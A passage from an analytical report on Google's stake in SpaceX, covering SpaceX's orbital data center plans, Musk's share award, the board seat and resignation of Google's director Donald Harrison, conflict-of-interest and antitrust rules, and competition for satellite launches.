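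Satellite companies often request permission for more satellites than they launch, because shrinking a constellation is easier than getting approval for a bigger one, so the million is best read as an upper limit. SpaceX still needs launch licenses from the Federal Aviation Administration, which generally grants them one launch at a time.

The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision because so many satellites would interfere with telescopes. The Secure World Foundation, a space policy research group, had asked the FCC to consider the effects of more launches and of satellites burning up in the atmosphere. The FCC ruled that the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction.

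Five American companies on the foundation's list of orbital data center projects need FCC approval, and only SpaceX had it by the end of November.

### What SpaceX plans to build

Each of SpaceX's data center satellites would measure 70 to 75 meters, about the length of a jumbo jet, and would orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometers up, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. SpaceX expects the early ones to supply 100 kilowatts of computing power and later ones more. It hopes to start launching them in 2028 and to sell computing from orbit by the end of the decade. It plans to build them at its factory in Bastrop, Texas, which now makes Starlink equipment.

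SpaceX eventually wants to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year by launching a million tons of satellites annually. The two targets together imply a weight:

1,000,000 tons ÷ 100 gigawatts = 10 kilograms per kilowatt

A 100-kilowatt satellite would then weigh about one ton, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. The recent Starlink that Google's engineers used as their model weighs about 20 kilograms per kilowatt. SpaceX is therefore assuming that it can halve a satellite's weight per kilowatt while adding AI chips and the radiators to cool them. Thinner solar panels might make this possible. Otherwise, SpaceX would need twice as many launches.

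Launching a million tons a year would take 10,000 flights of the current Starship, or about 27 a day. A planned version that carries 200 tons would halve that.

The FCC's approval doesn't cover this plan either. It allows a million satellites, which at 100 kilowatts each would provide 100 gigawatts, so SpaceX would reach that limit in the first year at full speed. It would then need much more powerful satellites or permission for many more of them.

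SpaceX also wants to make its own chips. Terafab, a planned factory with Tesla and Intel, would produce chips, including some designed for use in space. The partners have agreed only on a general framework, with no timetable or budget. SpaceX expects to keep buying many of its chips from other companies. Google already designs its own chips and has one version in orbit.

Six months after Google announced Project Suncatcher, SpaceX called orbital computing "an incredibly difficult challenge" in its prospectus and claimed that no other company could meet it at scale any time soon. The claim is reasonable if "at scale" means thousands of large satellites by the early 2030s, because no other company can launch that much. But launch capacity is little evidence of who will build the better satellite.

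### Musk's award of 302 million shares

Musk's pay gives him a personal interest in orbital data centers. SpaceX has granted him 302,072,285 restricted Class B shares, worth about $44 billion at the price on 28 October. He keeps them only if two conditions are met:

- SpaceX's market value has to reach a series of targets, from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion in steps of $500 billion. Each of the 12 steps covers a twelfth of the shares.
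- SpaceX has to complete data centers off Earth that can deliver "100 terawatts of compute per year".

The award began in November 2025, when xAI promised Musk shares if its valuation rose. He had already earned the first part, about 25 million Class A shares, when SpaceX took over the award in the merger. In March 2026, SpaceX canceled those shares and the rest of the award and instead gave him the 302 million restricted shares, all of which he can vote immediately.

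The computing target is a bigger obstacle for Musk than the market value targets. At the October price, SpaceX was worth about $1.9 trillion, enough for the first two market value steps, but Musk keeps nothing until the company also meets the computing target.

That target is a thousand times SpaceX's stated goal of 100 gigawatts a year. SpaceX compares 100 gigawatts to a fifth of US electricity production, so 100 terawatts would be about 200 times that production. At 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the satellites would weigh a billion tons, which Starship could not realistically launch from Earth. The target makes sense only with something like the approach SpaceX has talked about, which is to build satellites on the Moon and launch them into space with an electromagnetic launcher.

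The award probably has little effect on how SpaceX treats Google in the next few years. SpaceX has to complete the data centers itself, so launching a few Google satellites would not bring 100 terawatts noticeably closer, and turning them away wouldn't either. Musk also has a more immediate interest in orbital computing, because the price of the SpaceX shares he already owns depends partly on investors believing in the plan.

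### Google's satellites compared with SpaceX's

Google has put AI hardware in orbit first, but SpaceX has the rockets and a far larger plan.

| | SpaceX | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First AI satellite | Expected in 2028 | Prototype in orbit since October 2026 |
| Next step | Selling computing from orbit by the end of the decade | Two satellites in 2027, several more in early 2029 |
| Size of the planned system | Up to 1 million satellites | 81 satellites in its published example |
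| Chips | Mostly bought, some of its own later | Its own TPUs |
| Rockets | Its own | Bought from SpaceX and Blue Origin |

Google's lead is small because its prototype can run its chips only briefly and the pair that will test the laser link has not yet flown. SpaceX has no comparable test of AI chips, but it has built thousands of satellites and operates more than 23,000 lasers between them. Google has yet to demonstrate laser links in orbit or mass production of satellites.

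The first useful satellites from the two companies may be about equally powerful. Google expects each of its 2029 satellites to have roughly the computing capacity of a data center rack, and a modern rack of AI chips can draw around 100 kilowatts, the same as SpaceX's early design. But Google has announced only enough satellites to fill one rocket, while SpaceX would need to launch 100,000 by 2035 to keep its full permission.

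Google's and SpaceX's satellites would also share the same part of space. Google's planned altitude is within SpaceX's range, and both companies want constant sunlight. Google's satellites would fly so close together that a cluster would have trouble dodging other satellites or debris without breaking formation. Google would need SpaceX to coordinate satellite movements with it, whichever company launched Google's satellites.

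SpaceX's plan could help Google in one way, because launch prices will fall to the level Google needs only if far more mass goes into orbit. If SpaceX launched its own AI satellites at the rate it is aiming for, they would add up to the 370,000 tons in Google's projection in less than five months. But SpaceX would pass the savings on to Google only if competitors forced it to, or if it had more rockets than it could fill.

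### Musk's quarrel with Google over AI

Musk objected to Google's power in AI before Google invested in SpaceX. He was an early investor in DeepMind, the British AI company, and was friends with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. After the two argued about whether AI might replace humans, Musk thought Page didn't take the danger seriously.

When Musk learned in late 2013 that Google wanted to buy DeepMind, he and Luke Nosek, a SpaceX director who also sat on DeepMind's board, tried to raise money for a rival bid. According to biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk told DeepMind's chief executive that Page should not control the future of AI. The bid failed, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a year before it invested $900 million in SpaceX.

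In December 2015, Musk helped found OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and he has often described it as a counterweight to Google. By 2018 he thought OpenAI was losing to Google. He proposed attaching it to Tesla and argued, in an email OpenAI later published, that this was its only hope of matching Google. The other founders refused, and he left the board that year. He started xAI in 2023. In February 2024, after Gemini's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, he attacked Google repeatedly on X and called its AI racist.

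Google's executive stayed on SpaceX's board throughout. Musk's views on Google's AI evidently don't affect his willingness to take its money, and the compute contract is consistent with this. Since signing it, he has had a financial reason to speak well of Google's demand for computers, as he did in his November post on X.

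## What influence do the stake and the board seat give Google?

Google has less than 1% of the votes in SpaceX, and it no longer has an executive on the board. Donald Harrison, who had held the seat since 2015, resigned on 4 November 2026. Musk said Harrison left because his job at Google created too many conflicts of interest. The seat had given Google a close view of SpaceX's plans, but Musk alone had enough votes to take it away at any time.

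### Google's votes and Musk's

Most of Musk's shares are Class B, with ten votes each to Google's one. Just after the IPO, the votes divided as follows:

| Holder | Class A shares | Class B shares | Votes | Percentage of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk | 849 million | 5,219 million | 53.0 billion | 83.5% |
| Google | 551 million | – | 0.6 billion | 0.9% |
| Everyone else | 6,087 million | 384 million | 9.9 billion | 15.6% |
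| Total | 7,488 million | 5,603 million | 63.5 billion | 100% |

SpaceX's own figure for Musk is 84.4%, because it also counts 350 million Class B shares that he had the right to buy within 60 days. The extra shares that the banks took in the IPO and the few million that Google has added since June barely change Google's percentage.

The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of pension funds and other large investors, asked SpaceX to give every share one vote. It made the request in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter sent to Musk and the board three days before SpaceX's shares began trading. The letter put Musk's share of the votes at 85.1% before the IPO and 88.4% after it. The increase must be a mistake, since selling new shares to other people reduces his percentage.

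If each share had carried one vote, Google would have had 4.2% of the votes, almost five times its actual voting power. Musk would still have had about 46%, including the restricted shares he has yet to earn, so Google would have needed the support of nearly every other shareholder to outvote him.

Google's votes might matter if SpaceX and Tesla pursue the merger they are considering. Musk runs both companies, and when a controlling shareholder has an interest on both sides of a merger, companies sometimes require approval from a majority of the other shareholders. Google owns about 8% of the SpaceX shares that don't belong to Musk, so it would be the largest voter. Neither company has announced such a vote.

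### A seat that depended on Musk

SpaceX had eight directors at the time of the IPO. Under its charter, the holders of Class B shares elect 51% of the board, rounded up, which meant five of the eight. All shareholders together elect the rest, and Musk has most of those votes too.

The five Class B directors were Harrison, Musk, SpaceX's president Gwynne Shotwell, Antonio Gracias of Valor and Luke Nosek. Google owns no Class B shares, so it had no vote on its own executive's seat. Musk could have removed Harrison without giving a reason.

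Google can't choose a successor either, because only the Class B holders or the remaining Class B directors can fill an empty Class B seat. Google may have had a contractual right to nominate a director while SpaceX was private, as large investors often do, but the rights SpaceX disclosed at the IPO cover only the sale of Google's shares.

Even with a secure seat, Harrison would have had one vote in eight. As a director, he also had a legal duty to act in SpaceX's interest, regardless of who had put him on the board. But his pay gave him a reason to favor Google. SpaceX paid its outside directors no money or shares in 2025, and Harrison personally owned less than 1% of the company, so his living came from Google.

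A seat like this provides information and access. Directors normally see budgets, plans and large contracts before the public does, and they can raise problems directly with the chief executive. Harrison had both for more than eleven years. They were especially useful because he has led Google's partnerships and acquisitions worldwide since 2017. He also sits on the board of Reliance Jio, an Indian telecommunications company in which Google has invested.

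### Harrison's resignation

Harrison's resignation took effect when he notified SpaceX on 4 November. SpaceX disclosed it two days later, after the stock market closed. The company said he had no disagreement with it over its operations, policies or practices, according to Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years Amid Reported*. Companies routinely say this because US rules require them to disclose any such disagreement.

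Musk gave a more specific reason on X, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *谷歌高管哈里森辞去 SpaceX董事会职务* (2026). He thanked Harrison and praised him as a board member, but wrote that Harrison's role at Alphabet now created too many conflicts. This fits SpaceX's statement, since a director can have a conflict of interest without quarreling with anyone. Neither Harrison nor Google has publicly given a fuller account.

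By November, Google's seat on SpaceX's board had created several conflicts of interest. SpaceX had become a direct competitor in AI when it absorbed xAI in February, and Google had become one of SpaceX's largest customers in June. Fifteen days after Harrison left the board, Google announced that Blue Origin would carry out the first large Suncatcher launch, so Google had probably been talking to one of SpaceX's main rivals in rocketry while Harrison, its head of partnerships, was still a SpaceX director.

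The possible Tesla merger may also have played a part. Musk disclosed in October that SpaceX and Tesla had each formed a committee of independent directors to study it, but he has not named the members. Free Press Journal, citing Bloomberg, lists five directors besides Harrison whom SpaceX considered independent: Nosek, Ira Ehrenpreis, Roelof Botha, Steve Jurvetson and Randy Glein. Ehrenpreis is an awkward choice for SpaceX's committee because he also sits on Tesla's board. Harrison would have been awkward too, as an employee of the largest shareholder after Musk. It is unknown whether Harrison was ever on the committee.

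Nieuws.nl's *SpaceX-bestuurslid vertrekt na Amerikaanse midterms* (2026) reported that the SpaceX board member resigned the day after the US midterm elections. The timing is the only connection between the two events.

David Drummond, then Alphabet's chief legal officer, had left Uber's board in similar circumstances ten years earlier. He had joined it in 2013, the year Google's venture capital arm invested in the ride-hailing company. Google was developing self-driving cars, and Uber later started developing them too. *Alphabet Executive Resigns from Uber's Board Amid Growing Rivalry* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) relayed a report by The Information that Uber had barred Drummond from board meetings. If that is accurate, Alphabet had stopped getting information through the seat before Drummond gave it up.

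No comparable report exists about Harrison. SpaceX and Google have not disclosed whether he left the room when the board discussed the compute contract, the launch talks or Grok. Whether he negotiated for Google is also unknown. His department handles deals of this kind, but Google's cloud division and the Suncatcher team could have negotiated without him.

### SpaceX's rules on deals with insiders

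SpaceX adopted a policy at the time of its IPO that requires the board's audit committee to approve or reject deals worth more than $120,000 in which a "related person" has a material interest. Related persons include directors, executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of the company's common stock. A committee member with a material interest in a deal may not discuss it or vote on it.

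That bar on voting never affected Harrison, because he wasn't on the audit committee, whose first two members were Glein and Jurvetson. The policy doesn't require a conflicted director to stay away when the full board discusses a deal. The Council of Institutional Investors recommends a stricter rule, under which the director should disclose the conflict and abstain, and only directors without a conflict should deliberate.

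A deal with Google could fall under the policy in two ways. While Harrison was a director, he might have had a material interest in it through his job. Google's own stake could also bring a deal under the policy, even after his resignation, because Google holds about 7% of the Class A shares, above the 5% threshold. Any Suncatcher launch would easily exceed $120,000, so the committee should review it unless SpaceX has some reason for not treating Google as a 5% holder. SpaceX left Google off its list of such holders in June.

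The compute contract probably did not go through this review, because the companies signed it on 5 June and SpaceX planned to adopt the policy when it completed the IPO a week later. If SpaceX rented more chips to Google, as Musk says Google wants, that would be a new transaction under the policy.

The committee's review is a small obstacle for Google. It is meant to protect SpaceX from deals that favor insiders, so a larger stake brings more scrutiny and doesn't entitle Google to better terms. If SpaceX offered Google cheap launches because Google was a shareholder, the committee would have reason to object.

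### The business-opportunities clause

Directors normally have to offer a business opportunity to their company, if the company would want it, before taking it for themselves or another employer. SpaceX's charter frees its directors and their affiliates from this duty, even for opportunities that SpaceX would obviously pursue. The exception is an opportunity that reaches a director solely in his or her capacity as a SpaceX director.

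Suppose the founders of a company that makes satellite radiators had approached Harrison because he ran Google's acquisitions. He could have bought the company for Google without telling SpaceX. If they had approached him only because he was on SpaceX's board, the clause would not have protected him.

Google's choice of Blue Origin is a more realistic case, because SpaceX would have liked that business too. Under the clause, Harrison had no duty to steer the business to SpaceX, as long as he knew of it through his job at Google. Without the clause, a shareholder might have argued that a SpaceX director who helped send the work to a rival had been disloyal.

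Clauses like this are common at companies with venture capitalists on the board, because those investors back many firms in the same industry and would otherwise face constant claims. The Council of Institutional Investors objected to the breadth of SpaceX's version, noting that the people covered, including Musk, would be free to compete with the company. It asked SpaceX to reconsider.

The clause gave Google more freedom but no power over SpaceX. It covers opportunities but not confidential information, so Harrison would still have risked breaching his duty of confidentiality if he had told Google's Suncatcher team what SpaceX's satellites would cost.

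### Who can challenge a deal in court

SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where the law makes it hard to sue directors over a conflict of interest. A shareholder who sues a director of a listed Texas company for having an interest in one of its contracts must prove misconduct beyond the interest itself, such as fraud or a knowing violation of the law.

SpaceX shareholders also need at least 3% of the company's shares, alone or as a group, to bring a derivative suit. In such a suit, shareholders sue on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. The 3% threshold is about 395 million shares, worth about $57 billion at the late October price. The Council of Institutional Investors criticized this threshold, along with bylaws that ban class actions and send many disputes to arbitration.

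Google is one of the few shareholders that can meet the threshold for suing on SpaceX's behalf alone, and this may be the most substantial right its stake carries. If Musk made SpaceX overpay for another of his companies, Google could ask a court to intervene. But any damages would normally go to SpaceX, and a suit would not get Google a rocket or a lower price. Google would also be suing Musk while using his chips to serve Gemini's business customers.

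The same rules make it hard for shareholders to challenge deals that favor Google. A pension fund that thought SpaceX was charging Google too little for satellite launches would have to find other investors with tens of billions of dollars of shares before it could sue. Since Musk controls the board, the terms Google gets depend mainly on what he is willing to accept.

### Was Harrison an independent director?

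Before the IPO, SpaceX's board classified Harrison as independent, partly because past payments between Google and SpaceX were small enough to allow it. Within days, that reason no longer applied because of the compute contract.

Nasdaq, where SpaceX's shares trade, has a test for directors who work for a customer or supplier. A director is not independent if he or she is an executive officer of an organization whose payments to or from the company exceed 5% of the recipient's revenue, or $200,000 if that is more. The test covers the current financial year and the three before it.

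When Google pays for chips, the recipient is SpaceX. Google's full fee for the last three months of 2026 is:

3 × $920 million = $2.76 billion

This would be within the limit only if SpaceX's revenue for the year were more than $55 billion. Its second-quarter revenue was $7.81 billion, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). The AI segment grew by about $5 billion in the third quarter, which suggests total revenue of roughly $13 billion for that quarter. To reach $55 billion, SpaceX would have to double that in the fourth quarter. If its 2026 revenue is $45 billion, the limit is $2.25 billion, and Google's payments will pass it in December even excluding the reduced summer fees.

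The excess is much larger in 2027, when a full year of the contract costs Google $11.04 billion. SpaceX would need revenue of about $221 billion for that payment to stay within the limit. Because the test covers the previous three years, payments above the limit in 2026 would count against a Google executive until the end of 2029, even if Google gave notice in January.

This matters only if Harrison is an "executive officer" of Google. Nasdaq uses the definition in US securities law, which covers a company's president, its top finance officers, the heads of its main divisions or functions, and anyone else who makes policy for the whole company. Harrison is president of one department, Global Partnerships and Corporate Development, not of the company. Alphabet has named about half a dozen executive officers in its recent annual filings, and he was not among them.

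However, deciding which companies Google buys and works with could reasonably count as a main function. Alphabet's list is strong evidence but not conclusive, because the definition depends on what a person does.

If he was not an executive officer, the 5% limit did not apply to him. The board still had to decide whether any relationship would interfere with his independent judgment, and a contract of this size makes it hard to conclude that none would.

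Losing the "independent" label would have had few formal consequences. Musk has more than half the votes, which makes SpaceX a "controlled company", and Nasdaq does not require such companies to have a majority of independent directors. Harrison sat on neither of the two standing committees that SpaceX set up for the IPO. Whether he counted as independent became more important in October, when the company needed independent directors to assess the Tesla merger.

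The Council of Institutional Investors says at least two-thirds of any board should be independent. At the IPO, SpaceX counted five of its eight directors (62.5%) as independent. If it had not counted Harrison as independent, the share would have been half.

### The law on interlocking directorates

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law from 1914, bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time, an arrangement called an interlocking directorate. Someone in both positions could share prices and plans or help the companies avoid competing, but the ban applies without proof that this happened.

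The ban applies only to corporations above a certain size, which regulators adjust each year. In 2026, each company needed capital and retained profits of more than about $54 million. There are also exceptions when the companies compete very little, based on their sales in the last completed financial year:

- either company's competing sales are below about $5.4 million;
- either company's competing sales are below 2% of its total sales; or
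- each company's competing sales are below 4% of its total sales.

Google and SpaceX are far above the size threshold, and the exceptions depend on which products count as competing. Advertising, which brings in most of Google's revenue, is the clearest overlap. For SpaceX, 2% of 2025 revenue is only about $374 million, a small part of the revenue of the segment that includes X.

Google would have a better argument if only AI chatbots counted, because Alphabet's direct sales of Gemini may well have been less than roughly $8 billion, or 2% of its 2025 revenue. Computer rental hardly counted in 2026, because the test uses the previous year's sales and SpaceX signed its first large customer in May 2026. Orbital data centers, the rivalry that matters most for the launch talks, didn't count yet because neither company had sold anything from one.

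A case against Harrison's board seat would have started with SpaceX's own description of Google as a key competitor. But section 8 covers only directors and officers elected or chosen by a company's board. Harrison is not a director of Alphabet, and it isn't publicly known whether any Google board formally appointed him. If none did, he personally held only one of the two positions that the law bars a person from holding together.

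Antitrust agencies argue that a company can itself be the "person" in the law, and that it breaks the rule when it sends an employee to sit on a competitor's board on its behalf. They call this deputization. In 1991, a federal court in New York allowed such a claim to proceed when the French company Schneider tried to put its nominees on the board of Square D, an American competitor. Harrison joined SpaceX's board as part of Google's investment, which fits the theory well, but few courts have ruled on the theory.

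The law also allows a year to fix the problem if a director was eligible when elected and the company's business then changes. If that year began with the xAI merger, Harrison would have had until February 2027. The grace period would not help if the companies already competed enough before the merger to make him ineligible, for example in internet access.

The best-known precedent also involved Google. Its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, joined Apple's board in 2006, when the two companies hardly competed. Google then released the Android phone system and the Chrome browser. By May 2009 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, was looking into the arrangement. Schmidt resigned from Apple's board that August, a few weeks after Google announced an operating system for computers. Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, said Schmidt would have had to sit out too much of each meeting to be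 useful. Arthur Levinson, a director of both companies, left Google's board in October, and the FTC never brought a case.

Schmidt's legal position was much clearer than Harrison's, because he was an Apple director while he was Google's chief executive. But Jobs and Musk gave nearly the same reasons for the departures. In both cases a friendly investor or partner had become a competitor, and its executive could no longer take part in much of the board's work.

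No regulator has announced an inquiry into Harrison's seat, and no lawsuit or formal complaint about it is publicly known. The FTC and the Justice Department often look into such cases privately, so they may have asked about this one. The usual remedy is for the person to leave one of the two positions, which Harrison has already done. Section 8 does not restrict Google's shares or its votes, but it would matter again if Google tried to put another executive on SpaceX's board.

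## Did the stake shape the launch talks?

Google's stake gave it a strong reason to want SpaceX's IPO to succeed, but almost no reason to buy a launch from SpaceX if another company offered a better deal. SpaceX's lead in the launch market is enough to explain why Google talked to it. Amazon and OneWeb, which compete with Starlink and are not known to own SpaceX shares, have both bought SpaceX launches. No participant in the talks has said publicly whether Google's board seat helped.

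### What a launch is worth to Google as a shareholder

Google owns 4.2% of SpaceX, so it has a claim on about 4 cents of each dollar of SpaceX's profit. Suppose it buys a whole Falcon 9 at the list price of $74 million, and SpaceX keeps 75% of that as profit, the highest estimate for its current launches. Google's share of the profit is:

$74 million × 75% × 4.2% = $2.3 million

This amounts to a rebate of about 3%, and Google would not receive it in cash unless SpaceX paid a dividend. If a competitor offered an equally good launch for $70 million, Google would do better to accept. The rebate stays at about 3% for larger orders. Launching a one-gigawatt system would cost about $4 billion at Google's target price, and Google's share of the profit would be about $126 million.

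SpaceX's share price matters far more to Google. A 1% rise from the IPO price of $135 adds:

551.2 million shares × $1.35 = $744 million

That would pay for ten Falcon 9 launches, and a rise of just 0.1% would pay for one.

However, the revenue from a launch contract could hardly raise SpaceX's value by 1%, which is almost $18 billion, or about 240 times the price of a Falcon 9 launch. The contract would have to work as a signal to investors, who might have taken SpaceX's own plans for orbital data centers more seriously if Google was paying to launch one.

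Google did little to send that signal. When it confirmed the talks in May, it said it was speaking to other launch companies too, and it announced no launch contract before the IPO. It also had little to gain from a brief jump in SpaceX's share price, because it could sell almost none of its shares in June.

Google's choice of Blue Origin in November is better evidence on whether the stake shaped the talks. If news of the choice lowered SpaceX's share price by even 0.1%, Google lost about $80 million on paper, roughly the cost of a New Glenn launch. Google either didn't expect the news to affect the price or chose Blue Origin regardless.

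None of this reveals what anyone at Google intended, since the people who choose rockets may never think about the stake. In their paper, the Suncatcher engineers sound like customers rather than shareholders, because they look forward to competition that would cut SpaceX's margins.

In *Google is now a glorified venture-capital fund*, Nguyen reports that Michael Ewens, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, suggested the stake could put Google first in line if SpaceX eventually sells computing from orbit. But the shareholder rights that SpaceX has disclosed include no such priority, and Anthropic has shown more public interest in SpaceX's orbital computing capacity than Google has.

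### SpaceX's lead and the other rockets

SpaceX made 165 of the world's 325 orbital launches in 2025, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches*, a regular count by an American consulting firm. Its share of what those rockets carried is larger:

| Period | SpaceX's share of spacecraft | SpaceX's share of mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 85% | 82% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 86% | 86% |
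| Second quarter of 2026 | 69% | 67% |

The second-quarter drop is large, but SpaceX still launched twice as much mass that quarter as the rest of the world combined, according to BryceTech.

These shares overstate how much SpaceX sells to others, because most of its rockets carry its own satellites. Canales (2026), in *Every Constellation Is Now a Starship Derivative*, counts 123 Falcon 9 flights for Starlink in 2025. That left 42 for everyone else, including governments, which is still far more than Blue Origin's two launches that year.

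Kasaboski (2026), in *The satellite launch bottleneck may soon leave operators stranded*, estimated that SpaceX has 58% of the world's capacity to launch satellites of five or six tons, Chinese and Russian companies have 32%, and everyone else has 10%. US export rules and sanctions prevent Google from using the Chinese and Russian rockets. SpaceX therefore has about 85% of the capacity that an American customer could use, though it needs much of that for Starlink.

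The main Western alternatives all had problems in 2026:

| Company | Rocket | Situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue Origin | New Glenn | Failed to deploy a customer's satellite in April; exploded on 28 May; due to fly again in January 2027 |
| United Launch Alliance (ULA) | Vulcan | Out of use for military missions from February because of a booster problem; failed on 15 November with 40 Amazon satellites aboard |
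| Arianespace | Ariane 6 | Flying, but with 18 launches committed to Amazon |
| Rocket Lab | Electron | Flying often, but carries only about 300 kilograms |

Rocket Lab is also developing a larger rocket, Neutron, which had not flown when the launch talks became public.

Launches are in short supply. Before the Vulcan failure, the research firm Quilty Space forecast a shortfall of about 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030, with 2028 the worst year (Novelly, 2026, *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*). New launch companies are unlikely to close the gap soon, since they have averaged fewer than three launches a year in their first five years. Canales reports that customers now have to book about 36 months ahead, up from 12, and that SpaceX has stopped taking bookings for shared flights beyond late 2028.

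Google said it had contacted SpaceX and other launch companies, as any company planning to launch satellites in 2027 and 2029 would have done in this market.

The shortage also makes the Blue Origin order harder to interpret. Google may have wanted a second supplier or to avoid depending on a competitor, but SpaceX may also have had nothing suitable to sell for early 2029. SpaceX plans to fly Falcon 9 less as it moves to Starship, which some in the industry think was designed mainly around Starlink satellites. If Google had no real choice, the order is weaker evidence of how it weighed its stake in SpaceX.

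### Amazon's change of mind

Amazon had better reasons than Google to avoid SpaceX. Its satellite internet network, Amazon Leo (formerly Project Kuiper), competes with Starlink, and its founder, Jeff Bezos, owns Blue Origin. In April 2022, Amazon announced the largest commercial launch order in history, with Arianespace, Blue Origin and ULA. It ordered nothing from SpaceX, even though none of the three new rockets it chose had flown. Amazon said that using several companies reduced the risk of delays and helped it get good long-term prices.

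A pension fund that owned Amazon shares sued the company's directors in August 2023. According to SpaceNews, the fund alleged that Amazon's managers had told the board SpaceX was not under consideration, and that the board and its audit committee then spent "barely an hour" on the contracts, the second-largest capital expenditure in Amazon's history. The fund also said that Blue Origin would get nearly 45% of the money, some of it by selling engines to ULA, and that SpaceX was excluded because of Bezos's rivalry with Musk. Amazon called the claims "completely without merit".

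About three months later, Amazon ordered three Falcon 9 launches, which it said would provide "even more capacity" to keep the network on schedule (SatNews, *Amazon secures 3 launches with SpaceX to support Project Kuiper deployment*, 2023). The lawsuit may have encouraged the order, but Amazon also had a regulatory deadline and was still waiting for its other rockets to fly.

The courts never decided whether rivalry had kept SpaceX out. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in February 2025 because the fund had given no good reason to doubt the board's impartiality, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bezos-Musk Space Feud Case Lands at Delaware Supreme Court* (2025). Shareholders normally have to ask the board to act before suing on a company's behalf, and the fund had not shown that asking would be pointless. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal that November in a brief order,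 *Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund v. Bezos* (2025).

If the fund was right, ownership can affect the choice of a rocket, but Bezos's incentive was very different from Google's. He owned about a tenth of Amazon and nearly all of Blue Origin, so each extra dollar Amazon paid Blue Origin cost him about ten cents and brought him almost a dollar. Each extra dollar Google pays SpaceX costs Google the full dollar and returns about four cents through its stake.

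Amazon bought another ten Falcon 9 launches in late 2025. By January 2026, SpaceX had 13 of Amazon's 102 contracted launches, according to the company filing quoted in Zimmerman's *Amazon buys ten more launches from SpaceX to place its Leo satellites*. Amazon needed the launches because its license required 1,616 satellites in orbit by 30 July 2026, and in January it had launched 180 and expected to reach about 700. Kasaboski estimated in April that completing the first version of the network would take 26 more SpaceX launches, even if Amazon's other launch providers flew somewhat more often.

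Meanwhile, when Amazon asked the FCC for more time, SpaceX argued that Amazon's late satellites should lose their priority for radio frequencies. In June, the agency let Amazon keep launching but temporarily lowered the priority of those satellites (FCC's *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026)). SpaceX was evidently willing to sell launches to a rival while opposing it over spectrum.

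### OneWeb's emergency

OneWeb turned to SpaceX because it could no longer launch on Russian Soyuz rockets. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Russian space agency refused to launch OneWeb's next 36 satellites unless the British government sold its stake in the company and OneWeb guaranteed that armed forces would not use the network. OneWeb suspended its launches from Baikonur and announced an agreement with SpaceX less than three weeks later, on 21 March. SpaceX launched the first 40 satellites that December.

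OneWeb also bought launches from India, so it did not depend on SpaceX alone. Still, SpaceX agreed within weeks to help a competitor in serious trouble, though it could have refused.

Amazon and OneWeb show that a customer doesn't need a stake to get a launch from SpaceX. A stake might still get a customer a better price or an earlier date, but none of these companies has published its terms, so this is the hardest possibility to rule out for Google.

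### The board seat and long acquaintance

Google has known SpaceX for eleven years, and its head of partnerships, Donald Harrison, sits on SpaceX's board. That probably made the talks easier to start, since Harrison would have known whom to call and what SpaceX was likely to want.

No participant has publicly described how the talks began or who took part. When Musk commented on Harrison's resignation, he did not connect Harrison to any deal with Google.

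The contracts that became public show little sign that Google got special access. Google's prototype flew on a shared flight, which any customer can book. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft had a seat on SpaceX's board, yet Anthropic signed a larger contract for computers a month before Google signed its own, and Microsoft announced a Starlink agreement before Google did.

Harrison's seat could also have made the talks more awkward, because he had conflicts of interest. Any help he gave probably came early, since careful lawyers would have wanted him excluded once the companies discussed prices.

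### What SpaceX stood to gain

A Google launch contract would have brought SpaceX little money, and its main value in May would have been to help sell the IPO. Orbital data centers were central to SpaceX's pitch to investors, according to the Journal's story in To Vima, but nobody had built one. An order from Google, which had its own chips and a published design, would have been evidence that the market was real.

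A 1% higher price in the IPO would have brought SpaceX another $750 million, almost the same amount that Google's stake would have gained.

The news would also have had a drawback for SpaceX, which was telling investors that no other company could build orbital data centers at scale soon. A large Google order would have suggested that a very rich competitor disagreed.

SpaceX had little time to use such a contract to raise the price of the offering. Its *S-1/A* of 3 June, filed three weeks after the launch talks became public, already included the $135 price. The compute contract came two days later, so it could help SpaceX find buyers at that price but did not change it.

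After the IPO, SpaceX still had reasons to carry Google's satellites. If it turns Google away, Google's money goes to Blue Origin and helps pay for the rocket most likely to challenge Starship. Refusing to launch a competitor's satellites could also attract antitrust scrutiny, although US law rarely forces a company to deal with its rivals. Launches for outside customers also add to the total mass SpaceX puts into orbit, a figure it presents to investors as a key measure of its capacity.

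The main drawback for SpaceX is that a Falcon 9 carrying Google's satellites can't be used to launch Starlink's. SpaceX flies well over 100 times a year, so it can easily spare one or two launches. If Google eventually wanted hundreds of Starship flights for a full-size system, it would compete for rockets with SpaceX's own million-satellite plan, and SpaceX might well give its own satellites priority.

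### Are the deals circular?

Critics of the AI boom often say that companies invest in each other and then buy from each other, so the same money shows up as revenue in one place and as investment gains in another. The best-known example is Nvidia's 2025 plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a major user of its chips.

Google, SpaceX and Anthropic form a similar loop. In April 2026, Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic pays Google for TPUs and SpaceX for GPUs, while Google pays SpaceX for GPUs and owns shares in both companies. Alphabet's profit rises when their valuations rise. Nguyen reported that unrealized gains on shareholdings made up $36.9 billion of Alphabet's $62.6 billion net income in the first quarter of 2026.

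High valuations make the problem worse. At the IPO price, SpaceX was worth about 95 times its 2025 revenue. If investors valued Google's payments under the compute contract at the same multiple, each dollar of annual fees would add $95 to SpaceX's value and about $4 to Google's stake. Google would make a paper profit on its annual fees at any multiple above 24.

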